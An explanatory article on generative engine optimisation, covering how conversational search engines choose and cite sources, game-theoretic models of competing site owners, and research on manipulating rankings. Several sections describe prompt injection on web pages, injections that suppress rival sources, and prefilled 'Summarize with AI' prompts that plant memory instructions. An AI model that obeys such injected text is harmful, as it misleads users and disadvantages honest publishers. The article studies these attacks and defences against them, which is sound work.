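# Search ranking as a game between site owners and conversational search engines

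## How conversational search chooses and orders its sources

A conversational search engine retrieves web pages in response to a question and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to some of the pages. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its ordinary results all work roughly this way. These systems return a few paragraphs that name a handful of products or sources, some earlier than others, instead of the list of links that older search engines returned.

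The order of sources matters to site owners, meaning anyone who controls a page and gains when an answer names or cites it. Many of them now edit their pages to get a better place in the answers. This is called generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation (SEO), the older practice of moving a page up a list of search results. Rival pages can't all come first, so each owner's gain from an edit depends on what the others do, and researchers use game theory to study this competition.

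### From a question to a cited answer

When someone types "recommend a tablet", the engine rarely searches for those exact words. A language model first writes several search queries, a step that Google calls "query fan-out" in its guide for site owners. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet to the small models that ChatGPT and Gemini offer to software developers. ChatGPT's model turned each question into about four keyword-style queries. It added the current year to 23% of them and a brand that the user had not mentioned to 28%, so the tablet question might become "best tablets 2026" and a search for a particular Samsung model. Two runs of the same question on the same day produced queries that overlapped by only 2.7%.

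The search system then returns pages for these queries and pools them into one ranked list. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own list, so a page that the search step misses has no chance of being cited.

Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 for the queries ChatGPT had written, although about half came from websites that did appear there. It is less clear how closely Google's own AI products follow its ordinary rankings. Google tells site owners that its AI features retrieve pages from its ordinary index through its core ranking systems. Yet Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared AI Overviews with the first page of ordinary results for 7,439 queries and found that the two shared 18% of their sources on average. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery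 (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page, and *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports an overlap below 60% even with the top hundred results. Fan-out probably explains some of this difference, since a page can rank high for a query the user never typed. It can't explain all of it, at least for Gemini, because when Chen and Koudas looked up Gemini's own queries on Google, only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cited were in the top ten.

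Next the engine copies text from the selected pages into the language model's input, alongside the question. Retrieving documents and giving them to the model before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the input as a template that joins the engine's instructions, the user's question, and the text of each page, labelled "Document 1", "Document 2" and so on. Commercial systems may also cut pages into chunks or summarise them first. Because the instructions and page text are in the same input, the model may treat text on a page as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

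Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. The same input can yield different answers on different runs, so Pfrommer and colleagues treat a product's position as a probability distribution over many runs. In their test with eight tablets, GPT-4 Turbo tended to name Huawei's and Samsung's early, and CHUWI's ranked lowest on average. To separate the effect of the brand from that of the page, they had another model rewrite each page so that it described a rival's tablet in otherwise unchanged text. The CHUWI page did badly under almost every brand name, and the Samsung name did well with every page except CHUWI's. Both the brand and the page mattered, and their relative weight varied a lot between models and product categories.

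Brand knowledge can also get a product mentioned in an answer without a cited page to support it. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT mentioned a brand the user had not named, no cited page named the brand in 46% of cases.

### Retrieval order, input order and order of mention

Papers on this subject use the word "ranking" for three different things. Retrieval order is the ranked list that the search step returns. Input order is the order in which the engine places the pages in the model's input. Order of mention is the order in which the finished answer names products or cites sources. A page could easily come fourth in retrieval, seventh in the input and first in the answer. Pfrommer and colleagues score products by order of mention. With n products, the first one named gets n points, the next gets n − 1, and so on, while any product the answer leaves out gets zero.

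ChatGPT tends to cite the pages that rank highest in its retrieval list. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of the list, 12.2% of those at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. This could mean that the search step is good at finding pages worth citing, or that the model favours whatever comes first in its input. To distinguish these explanations, Chen and Koudas showed the models the same eight sources in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers, whatever its position.

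Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found a larger effect in GPT-4o-mini, an older small model. Moving a randomly chosen retail page to the front of the input raised its place among the citations by 2.77 positions on average, compared with 0.36 for the best method of rewriting the page's text. Moving news articles to the front raised them by 0.70 positions. Puerto and colleagues present this as evidence that classical SEO still works, which assumes that pages ranked high in retrieval appear early in the input. Some systems reorder pages after retrieval, so this assumption needs checking for each engine.

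On a classical results page, retrieval order mattered directly to site owners because users saw the list and, by a figure that Grossman and colleagues cite, made over 97% of their clicks on its first page. Users of a conversational engine see the answer instead of the list, so a high place in retrieval helps a site owner only through the citations it leads to. Among pages of the same website, how often and how high ChatGPT's search retrieved a page explained 32% of the variation in its citations. Fourteen properties of the pages themselves, from length to the presence of an FAQ block, explained 2.8%. Users don't see the input order either, and the experiment above suggests that it changes a page's probability of being cited by up to 17 percentage points on one engine and has no effect on another.

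The order of mention is the part that users see, and its value is the hardest to pin down, though it certainly doesn't come mostly from clicks. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. These users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of the pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those pages, compared with 15% of pages without an overview. The comparison is observational, but Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. A tablet maker may not mind, since a recommendation can sell a tablet without anyone visiting the maker's site, but a review site funded by advertising gets very little from a citation nobody clicks. The blog post *Content Promotion as a Strategic Game* calls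 the publisher's objective in chat-like systems "ill-defined". A formal model still has to assume some payoff, so it is worth checking which one each model uses.

### Classical SEO and web spam

Classical SEO aimed to influence the order of retrieved pages. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) uses the industry's distinction between "white hat" methods, which search engines accept, and "black hat" methods, which harm the search system. For white hat SEO, Google asks site owners for original content, clear headings, little duplication and pages that its crawler can reach.

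Keyword stuffing is the simplest black-hat method. Ranking functions have long scored a page partly on how well its words match the query, so the owner of a tablet shop could raise a page's score by repeating "best cheap tablet", even though the repetition made the page terrible to read. Search engines responded by also estimating page quality and marking down pages that looked stuffed.

Link farms exploited a different signal. PageRank, the score on which Google built its early ranking, treats a link to a page as evidence of the page's importance. Weikum and Spaniol, in lecture slides for the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, write the score of a page as

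p₀ = c · Σ pᵢ / |F(i)| + (1 − c)

where the sum runs over the pages that link to it. Each of those pages splits its own score pᵢ equally among its |F(i)| outgoing links, and c is a constant, typically 0.85. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15. Now let its owner create 100 empty pages, each with a single link pointing at the page to promote. Each one passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the target's score goes from 0.15 to 12.9, an 86-fold rise that has nothing to do with what the page contains.

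A research field grew up around detecting such manipulation. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defined web spamming as actions meant to mislead search engines into ranking pages "higher than they deserve", and catalogued the techniques so that others could build countermeasures. Researchers wrote detectors for link farms, for spam in blog comments and for cloaking, which means showing the search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors get. The definition is hard to apply because an engine has only its own estimate of what a page deserves. In practice, the engines set rules and enforce them. Google runs an automated detector, SpamBrain, and may rank offending sites lower or drop them from its results. PPC Land reported that on 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its spam policies also cover AI-generated responses.

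Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that even legitimate edits made in response to rankings change what is on the web, sometimes for the worse. Spam research mostly leaves out the site owners who make such edits, and detecting cheats doesn't address the effects.

### Site owners as players in a game

A game, in game theory, consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. Here the players are site owners, and a strategy is a version of a page. The ranker is the part of the search system that decides which sources appear and in what order. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) defines an owner's payoff as the probability that the ranker puts their page first, minus a penalty that grows with the distance between that page and the version the owner would have preferred to publish.

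In this example, two tablet review sites, A and B, have equally good pages. Each site can leave its page alone, edit it lightly to suit the ranker, or rewrite it fully. Ranking first adds 10 to a site's payoff. A light edit subtracts 2 and a full rewrite subtracts 6, because a page written for a machine serves human readers worse. The ranker always puts the more heavily adapted page first. If both are equally adapted, it chooses at random, with equal odds. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

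| | B leaves page | B edits lightly | B rewrites fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A leaves page** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **A edits lightly** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **A rewrites fully** | 4, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

A pure Nash equilibrium is a set of fixed choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The game in this table has none, as better-response dynamics show. In this process, players take turns making any change that raises their own payoff. If both pages start untouched, A edits lightly and goes from 5 to 8, which leaves B with 0. B rewrites fully and gets 4, and A, now at −2, restores its original page to get back to 0. B no longer needs a full rewrite, so it cuts back to a light edit and gets 8. Then A rewrites fully, B restores its original page, and A cuts back to a light edit. The sites are now where they were after the first move, and they can repeat this cycle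 forever. An equilibrium does exist if players may choose at random between strategies, because John Nash proved that every finite game then has one. Madmon and colleagues prove that a version with continuous edits also has no pure equilibrium when two publishers start from the same page, far from what users want, changes are costly enough, and the page closest to what users want always wins.

With a different ranker and everything else unchanged, level pages still have even odds of coming first. A page one step ahead comes first only 75% of the time, and a page two steps ahead always comes first.

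| | B leaves page | B edits lightly | B rewrites fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A leaves page** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 5.5 | 0, 4 |
| **A edits lightly** | 5.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **A rewrites fully** | 4, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

A light edit is now each site's best choice whatever the other does, so both sites settle on it from any starting point and stay there. Neither fully rewrites its pages any more. In this equilibrium each site earns 3, less than the 5 it would earn if both left their pages untouched.

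The two tables have the same sites, costs and prize. They differ only in the ranking rule, which determines what kind of pages the sites end up publishing. Kurland and Tennenholtz make the general point that different ranking functions entail different games. Economists call such a rule a mechanism, and choosing one well requires considering how people will respond to it as well as how it sorts existing pages.

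Their earlier review article, *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*, gives an example that involves no spam. A publisher has a page that mixes common information with some that exists nowhere else on the web. The ranker orders pages by their estimated probability of being relevant (the probability ranking principle), which favours pages that stick to the topic of the query. The publisher cares most about queries for the common information, so it deletes the unique information and its page ranks higher, but anyone who later searches for what was deleted finds nothing.

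Owners of pages in conversational search face the same kind of incentive, but they can see less of how the engine chooses and orders its sources. ChatGPT's developer interface returns the retrieval list, while Gemini's returns only the queries and the sources used, without a ranking. The method also seems to change over time. Chen and Koudas compared two-week windows of ChatGPT's citations and found that windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation between pages of the same website, while windows ten weeks apart shared 14%. An edit that is a better response when the owner makes it may therefore no longer help two months later.

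## How the threat model differs from that of classical search engine optimisation

A threat model is a description of who an attacker is, what they want, and what they can change and see. Search engines built their spam defences around site owners who stuff keywords or arrange links to rank higher in a list of results. Whether those defences still help in conversational search depends on how much of this threat model still applies.

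The attacker is much the same as in classical search engine optimisation (SEO). *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) assumes someone who owns a web page, or a plugin for an AI assistant, and wants the language model to favour their product over those of competitors, who may be trying the same thing. It calls text written for this purpose a preference manipulation attack. In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker fully controls several websites but cannot see the engine's intermediate steps. As with SEO, the owner may pay a specialist firm to do the work.

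| | Classical SEO | Conversational search |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A site owner, or an SEO firm working for one | A site owner, or a GEO firm working for one |
| **Goal** | A high place in the list of results, which brings visits | An early mention, a citation or a recommendation in the answer, and sometimes the removal of a rival |
| **What they can edit** | Their own pages and links, and posts on other people's sites | The same, but the text now enters a language model's input next to the text of rival pages |
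| **What they can observe** | The public list, with their own rank and everyone else's | The answer and its citations, which vary between runs, and seldom the engine's queries or its full retrieval list |
| **What they must achieve first** | The engine must index the page | The engine must retrieve the page for queries that it writes itself, and keep it through any reranking |

Google has never published its full ranking function, and SEO firms learned about it by changing pages and watching their rank. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore overstate how open classical engines were when they write that these engines rank by an algorithm, usually some variant of word-frequency scoring, while conversational engines are black boxes with no interpretable mechanism.

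Site owners find it harder to monitor their visibility in conversational search engines than in classical ones. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, sent 30 questions and reworded versions of them to seven OpenAI and Google models. For every question, the Google models cited a different set of websites when the wording changed. Some of this variation probably occurs between runs even when the wording stays the same, but owners face both kinds, so they learn little about whether an edit worked from a single answer. Firms such as Profound, Goodie and AirOps now sell services that repeatedly put the same questions to the engines and report how often a client's brand appears.

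### Text that acts as an instruction

A classical ranking function treats the words on a page as data. One standard scheme, tf-idf, multiplies the number of times a word appears on a page by the logarithm of the word's rarity across all pages. If 1,000 pages in a million contain "tablet", the rarity factor is log₁₀(1,000,000 / 1,000) = 3, so a page that uses the word five times scores 15 and one that uses it fifty times scores 150. Keyword stuffing inflates the count, but nothing the owner writes can change the formula. Classical engines also follow a few commands in a page's code, such as the noindex tag, which keeps a page out of the results, but these commands have fixed meanings and none of them raises a page's rank.

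With prompt injection, a sentence on a page can change the language model's task. Nestaas and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. In their 2024 tests, when a fictitious camera's page carried an injected instruction, Microsoft's Bing Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one.

This difference has the firmest basis of those claimed, but it could also be the first to shrink. Developers have begun to train models to prioritise instructions from the operator and the user over anything in retrieved text. Nestaas and colleagues couldn't test such defences inside commercial engines, and they noted that researchers had seldom tried them against attackers who adapt. By February 2026 Microsoft was reporting that several manipulations of Copilot no longer worked when its staff tried to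 reproduce them. An engine immune to prompt injection would still have to deal with manipulative pages that contain no instructions.

### Effects on other pages

Under tf-idf, the engine scores each page separately, so a page that stuffs keywords overtakes its rivals without changing their scores. PageRank lets one page affect another through links, but a page's score is a sum of positive terms, so a link can only help the page it points to. Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear black-hat technique for pushing a competitor down in classical search, other than removing links to the competitor's page.

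In a conversational engine, the model processes the retrieved pages together, so text on one page can change how the model treats another. To test this, Nestaas and colleagues built several fictitious news sites and put an injection on a separate page, with instructions to promote one of the sites and suppress the rest. Bing cited only the promoted site in at most 25% of runs, compared with the 95% to 100% they recorded when an injection promoted its own page. The attack worked best when the page with the injection came last in the search results, whereas an SEO firm would want its page to come first. In 80% of the successful runs, the answer didn't mention the page with the injection.

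They also tried a version on real search results, using their laboratory's GitHub page to host a footnote that disparaged other sources of information about the lab. Bing Copilot and Perplexity then often failed to cite the lab's main website, even though it was the top search result.

Sabotage is older than language models. Nestaas and colleagues mention one method in a footnote: the attacker uses banned techniques to boost a competitor's page and hopes that the search engine will punish the competitor for them. Google's spam policies also describe hackers who break into a site and insert their own text. These older methods needed either a mistake in the engine's spam enforcement or a break-in. A prompt injection on a third page needs neither, and it leaves the rival's page and its place in retrieval unchanged, so a rival who checked both would find nothing wrong.

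The attacker still has to get the third page retrieved for the same question, and a success rate of one in four is modest. The figures come from a single engine in 2024, and the attack succeeded more often against Perplexity.

### Persuasion without instructions

Some manipulation consists of ordinary claims. Nestaas and colleagues found that models most readily adopt text that closely resembles the user's question. When a camera's page made its claim in nearly the user's words, that camera was the only one in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. With plugins, mild praise had no effect, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any instruction to the model.

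Matching the wording of likely queries is standard SEO, and search engine companies encourage it. Tf-idf gives the words "best tablet" the same score whether the page asserts that a tablet is the best, denies it or quotes somebody else. With classical search, the user still has to open the page and decide whether to believe it. In a conversational search engine, a language model processes the meaning of the sentence and may repeat the claim in the answer as a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) therefore measures whether an engine endorses manipulated content, and doesn't count a citation alone as success.

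A page can manipulate a conversational search engine without making false claims. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied seven GEO methods that rewrite a page while preserving its facts. The rewritten pages have more of the features that models tend to favour, such as statistics, citations and an authoritative tone. The attacks succeeded 50.32% of the time, averaged over five language models. Defences that look for injected instructions or check facts would not detect these pages, because they contain neither injected instructions nor false claims.

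### Telling manipulated answers from honest ones

Pfrommer and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell from an answer whether a page has deceived the model, because nobody knows the "correct" order without the unmanipulated pages. They add that existing filters against harmful content don't directly transfer, because an answer that names CHUWI's tablet first contains nothing harmful.

Pfrommer and colleagues contrast ranking manipulation with jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into producing things like bomb-making instructions. Anyone can recognise a bomb recipe, but a conversational search engine's ranking has no correct order to check it against. This is right, but the contrast mostly disappears when the comparison is with classical SEO. An ordinary results page has no correct order either, which is why Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina had to define spam by what a page "deserves".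 Spam researchers instead looked for traces of techniques such as link farms and cloaking, so the useful comparison is whether the new techniques leave traces too.

*GEO-Bench* (2026) reports on 15 ways of editing a page, using a language model to judge whether someone had tampered with the text. The judge separated the crudest edits from clean text almost perfectly. It did much worse with a fixed threshold, which an engine would need in practice. At a threshold that flagged 6% of untouched pages, it caught about three quarters of the edits that added quotations or statistics, 31% of general content improvements and only 10% of rewrites in an authoritative tone.

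These rates are worse than they look, because most pages have presumably not been manipulated. If 50 of 1,000 pages had an authoritative rewrite, the judge would flag 5 of them along with 57 of the 950 untouched pages, so more than nine in ten flagged pages would be false positives.

A perplexity filter does no better. It measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so it catches attacks that look like strings of random characters. Pages altered with the subtler methods in *GEO-Bench* passed because they were more predictable than the originals.

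Manipulation may be detectable from who publishes a page. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a commercial GEO network on three Chinese content platforms. Its rule flagged an account if it promoted several unrelated clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. An annotator who reviewed a sample of accounts without seeing these signals agreed with 92.3% of the rule's positive identifications. The method resembles how investigators used to find link farms, and it works even when the text itself shows no sign of manipulation. However, it detects coordinated campaigns, so it would miss a single owner rewriting a single page.

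### Getting retrieved

The most serious objection to treating this as a new threat is that a page must still be retrieved before its text can have any effect. Most experiments do not test this step. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the attacker's page has already been selected, and limit the edits so that it should stay relevant to the same queries. Nestaas and colleagues told the engines to search a domain that the researchers owned. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticises the GEO literature more broadly because studies usually edit a page that is already in the model's input and never check that the search step would still return the edited version.

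Chen and colleagues tested how much protection the step gives. They searched Google for 11,800 terms and selected 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam site in the top 50 results, 200 for each of five classical techniques, including keyword stuffing, cloaking and link farms. Then they sent the queries to nine conversational engines. On average, out of every 1,000 attempts, the engines declined to search in 157, searched but didn't retrieve the spam site in about 828, and retrieved the site but left it out of the final references in about 13. About 2 attempts succeeded, so the blocking rate was 99.78%.

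The figure probably makes the engines look more resistant to spam than they are. Every site in the test had succeeded on Google, and conversational engines often draw on other indexes. ChatGPT retrieves few of the pages in Google's top results, so it may miss a spam site for the same reason that it misses the legitimate pages around it. Many of the queries also concerned illegal goods, and ChatGPT didn't search at all for 76% of the full set of queries. Still, the test shows that someone who buys a classical spam campaign for Google shouldn't expect it to work on ChatGPT as well.

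Attackers can instead target the pipeline that conversational search engines use. Chen and colleagues set up 450 websites to test seven techniques designed for it. Two of them, stuffing a page with queries the engine is likely to write and splitting its text into segments, doubled the rate of successful manipulation over the baseline.

There is also good evidence that conversational search engines retrieve articles placed by commercial operators. Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. By following client names from these accounts to others, they identified 1,985 accounts with 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. They then asked nine engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the shopping questions that such articles target. Known accounts of the network had published 4.5% of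 the cited pages that they could open. The share rises to 20% if every page that names the client in question is counted, but that includes genuine press coverage.

Hardly anyone reads these accounts; the median account on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, had nine followers. The network relies on the platform's reputation and does best on platforms with ties to the engine. Among accounts that had promoted the clients in the test, the engines cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao, which Baidu owns, and 4 of 391 on Bilibili. Tang and colleagues conclude that GEO has the same objective as search spam but a different mechanism, since spammers typically had to run or hack websites and build links to them.

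The contrast is a little less sharp than this, because Google already has a policy against third-party content placed on a well-regarded site mainly to borrow its ranking, which suggests that SEO firms had also discovered the tactic. Perhaps the bigger change is that the article itself no longer has to attract a visitor. It only has to be among the couple of dozen pages that the engine reads.

It is less certain whether the clients get their money's worth. In a second set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time, which seems high for a little-known brand, and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. But Tang and colleagues found no relation between how often answers named a client and how many articles the client had published in the previous year. Depending on the product category, some clients appeared in nearly every answer and others almost never, and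 some would have appeared anyway because of independent coverage.

### Where optimisation becomes attack

Researchers commonly divide GEO methods into white-hat and black-hat, a distinction SEO firms used before them. Puerto and colleagues call a method white-hat if it improves the content so that the model rates the page as more relevant, and black-hat if it is adversarial. This distinction is hard to apply to a page whose content was improved only to raise the model's rating.

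Li and colleagues distinguish benign from malicious optimisation by the owner's intent, and say that the mechanism is the same. Wen and colleagues propose a test that is easier to apply, which is whether the owner keeps pages truthful and verifiable. Both kinds of owner seek visibility, they say, but malicious ones drop that constraint. Google's spam policy uses a third standard, defining spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Since a clarification on 15 May 2026, this has included "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google doesn't define "manipulate", so much depends on the specific practices that the policy lists.

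A defence against GEO may demote pages that were rewritten only to make them clearer. For example, the owner of a tablet shop might have a language model tidy a rambling product page in the hope of more citations. Google recommends clear pages, and Wen and colleagues would call this rewrite benign. GEO Defender, a system built by Li and colleagues, trains the engine's reranker to rank the original version of a page above the version that a GEO method has rewritten. With added guidance for the model that writes the answer, this cut the average success of attacks from 50.32% to 6.20% and preserved 94.12% of the use of benign pages. But the training data's benign pages had not been rewritten by any GEO method. If honest and dishonest owners use the same rewriting tool and differ only in intent, a reranker that has learned to recognise the tool's output will demote both owners' pages.

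Suppose a shop owner adds the claim that a tablet's battery lasts 11 hours. The claim makes the page more useful if someone measured the battery life and is deceptive by any standard if the owner made the number up, but the text is identical in both cases. Li and colleagues make the same point about statistics and citations in general, which are signs of good pages as well as manipulated ones. The judge in *GEO-Bench* flagged about three quarters of such additions, but it checked for signs of editing, and an edit can be true. The truthfulness test of Wen and colleagues correctly separates these two cases, but it requires the engine to check the number.

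A company can publish a "best of" list that ranks its own product first. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little effort this takes. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he put a page on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and with about 20 minutes' work got ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to describe him as highly skilled at it. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Germain, describes the same trick working on Google's AI Overviews.

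Gizmodo notes, though, that Google's data show practically no searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. With no competing pages, a page is easily retrieved and the model has no other source to compare its claim with. The test is therefore good evidence about obscure subjects but weak evidence about competitive searches such as "best tablet".

The Chinese network used the same format in crowded markets. Ranked lists and similar buying guides grew from 16% of the promotional articles on its core Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many of which placed the brand first in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two runs out of three, but Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

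Google's policy has no specific rule against ranking oneself first, which leaves only its general ban on manipulation. Its rule on scaled content covers mass-produced pages with little value. Its rule on paid articles concerns the links in them, but a conversational engine may pick up a brand name that has no link.

The truthfulness test doesn't settle the case either, since "best" is often a matter of opinion and a paid list may contain no false statement. Wen and colleagues treat undisclosed commercial influence as a separate risk, which suggests that they don't regard truth as sufficient. China's Advertising Law requires that readers be able to identify advertising, so as Tang and colleagues read it, an unlabelled article for a paying client is covert advertising even if it is entirely accurate.

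Disclosure seems the better standard for this case, but it is hard to enforce. Wen and colleagues propose that engines label an answer when its sources carry unambiguous commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsored-link tags. They considered the objection that labels would be unreliable and would reduce readers' trust in honest pages, and chose such signals to avoid false alarms. But the accounts that Tang and colleagues found pose as news outlets and experts, and an operator who hides a payment has a strong reason to omit the tag.

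Rules about format are easy to get round as well. In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast in China exposed a GEO service that had made major assistants recommend a fictitious product. Articles with a ranking in the title fell from 50% of the network's output on its core Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, as the accounts moved to buyers' questions and other formats. Tang and colleagues can't tell whether the operators were evading scrutiny or their clients wanted something different.

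The standards agree on hidden instructions. Google has long banned text that visitors can't easily see, including white text on a white background, and the injection in the camera test by Nestaas and colleagues was white text in a tiny font. An instruction in plain view doesn't break the rule on hidden text, but it is still an obvious attempt to manipulate the answer.

Microsoft's findings of February 2026 suggest that legitimate businesses, as well as scammers, try to plant instructions in AI assistants. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts ("over 50" in the report's summary) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. They had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages or in emails. Clicking a button opens the user's AI assistant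 with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in later conversations. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools whose makers advertise them as a way to grow a site's presence in AI memory.

Microsoft didn't measure how often the prompts worked, and reports only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, so the finding is about what ordinary companies are willing to try. The method also doesn't fit the threat model in the table, because the text arrives as though the user had typed it and not on a retrieved page. An engine that learned to ignore every instruction in its search results would still follow this one. The company needs a user to click the button, but it doesn't need to appear in the search results. Google's spam policy covers responses in Google Search and doesn't extend to a button that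 opens ChatGPT or Claude.

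## The attacker's aim as an optimisation problem

An owner who edits a page for a language model usually wants one product to appear earlier in the answer. Pfrommer and colleagues stated this aim as an optimisation problem in 2024, and several later papers use some version of it to measure attacks.

### From pages to a distribution of scores

The formulation starts after retrieval. A user has asked a question Q, such as a request for a laptop recommendation, and the search step has returned n documents, d₁ to dₙ, which describe the products p₁ to pₙ. A template T joins these with the engine's instructions into one prompt, and may shuffle the documents each time. The language model M then writes the response R, which can also vary between runs:

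R = M(T(Q, D, P, U_T), U_M)

D and P are the lists of documents and products. U_T stands for chance in the template and U_M for chance in the model.

A product's score in a response depends on its order of mention, from n for the first product down to 0 for any left out. Running the same question with the same pages many times produces a probability distribution over these scores.

Pfrommer and colleagues illustrate this with two laptops, a MacBook Pro and a Dell XPS. Five outcomes are possible. The first three probabilities below are theirs, and the last two are hypothetical values that bring the total to 1.

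| Response | MacBook's score | Dell's score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only the Dell | 0 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Names the Dell, then the MacBook | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Names the MacBook, then the Dell | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Names only the MacBook | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The MacBook's expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4. The Dell's is 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. Each laptop comes first in half of the responses, but the Dell has the lower expected score because the model omits it twice as often.

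### The attacker's problem

The attacker controls one page, d\*, and wants to promote its product, p\*. They add a text a to the start of the page and choose it to

maximise E[S\*], subject to a ∈ A

where S\* is the product's score once the text is on the page, E is the average over both sources of chance, and A is the set of edits the attacker may make. The question, the other pages, the template and the model all stay as they were.

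Pfrommer and colleagues note that an attacker could instead maximise the probability of coming first. The two aims can favour different edits. Suppose Dell is choosing between texts A and B. With A, the model names the Dell first in 60% of responses and omits it from the rest, for an expected score of 1.2. With B, the model names the Dell first in 50% of responses and second in the other 50%, for an expected score of 1.5. Compared with no edit, A raises the Dell's chance of coming first but lowers its expected score from 1.3 to 1.2. Dell should prefer A only if buyers rarely look past the first product named.

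The scoring also counts every step equally, so a rise from eighth to seventh is worth as much as a rise from second to first. Pfrommer and colleagues chose it because it is easy to interpret, but it probably undervalues the top places. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, maximise the probability that the product lands in the top k places, where k might be 1, 3 or 5. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measures how often AI agents buy each of eight products over 200 trials, which is closer to what a seller wants.

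The permitted set A matters because an attacker with no limits could replace the whole page, so a success rate means little unless we know which edits the attacker was allowed to make. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the added text or its perplexity. Other researchers have used the set to describe different kinds of attacker. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* lets the seller reword a description but not invent features or add irrelevant keywords. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) allows false claims, but only on a page that already mentions the product. *Responsible Generative Engine Optimization* (Huang, Cheng and Zeng, 2026) proposes a search for text that improves the ranking without seeming manipulative to readers.

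Pfrommer and colleagues keep the added text modest mainly so that the search step should still return the page. As a preliminary check, they measured similarity with embeddings, the lists of numbers that many search systems use to compare the meaning of texts. The median similarity between an edited page and its original was 0.93, compared with 0.47 between two different pages in their data. The edited page clearly kept its topic, but whether it is retrieved also depends on how it ranks against the other candidates.

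*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tests that step directly. About a fifth of the attacks on pages ranked tenth failed at retrieval, and the pages that got through tended to rank lower than in tests with a fixed set of pages. The type of search that Pfrommer and colleagues used did better than most, with 88.3% of its pages surviving retrieval. Attacks that use the model's internal workings to build strings of tokens lost about a quarter of their pages. Holding the retrieved pages fixed is therefore a fair approximation for fluent text, though it slightly overstates the attacker's success. It has also become the standard way to compare GEO methods, according to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026).

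### Visibility as a share of the answer

Order of mention suits a laptop maker, but a news site may care more about how much of the answer relies on its article. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, the paper that introduced generative engine optimisation, measure a source's visibility by the length and position of the sentences that cite it:

visibility of c = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) ÷ Σ |s|

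The first sum runs over the sentences that cite source c, and the second over all sentences in the answer. |s| is the number of words in sentence s, pos(s) is its position, and |S| is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several sources, its words are divided equally among them. A final rescaling makes the visibilities of all the sources in an answer add up to 1.

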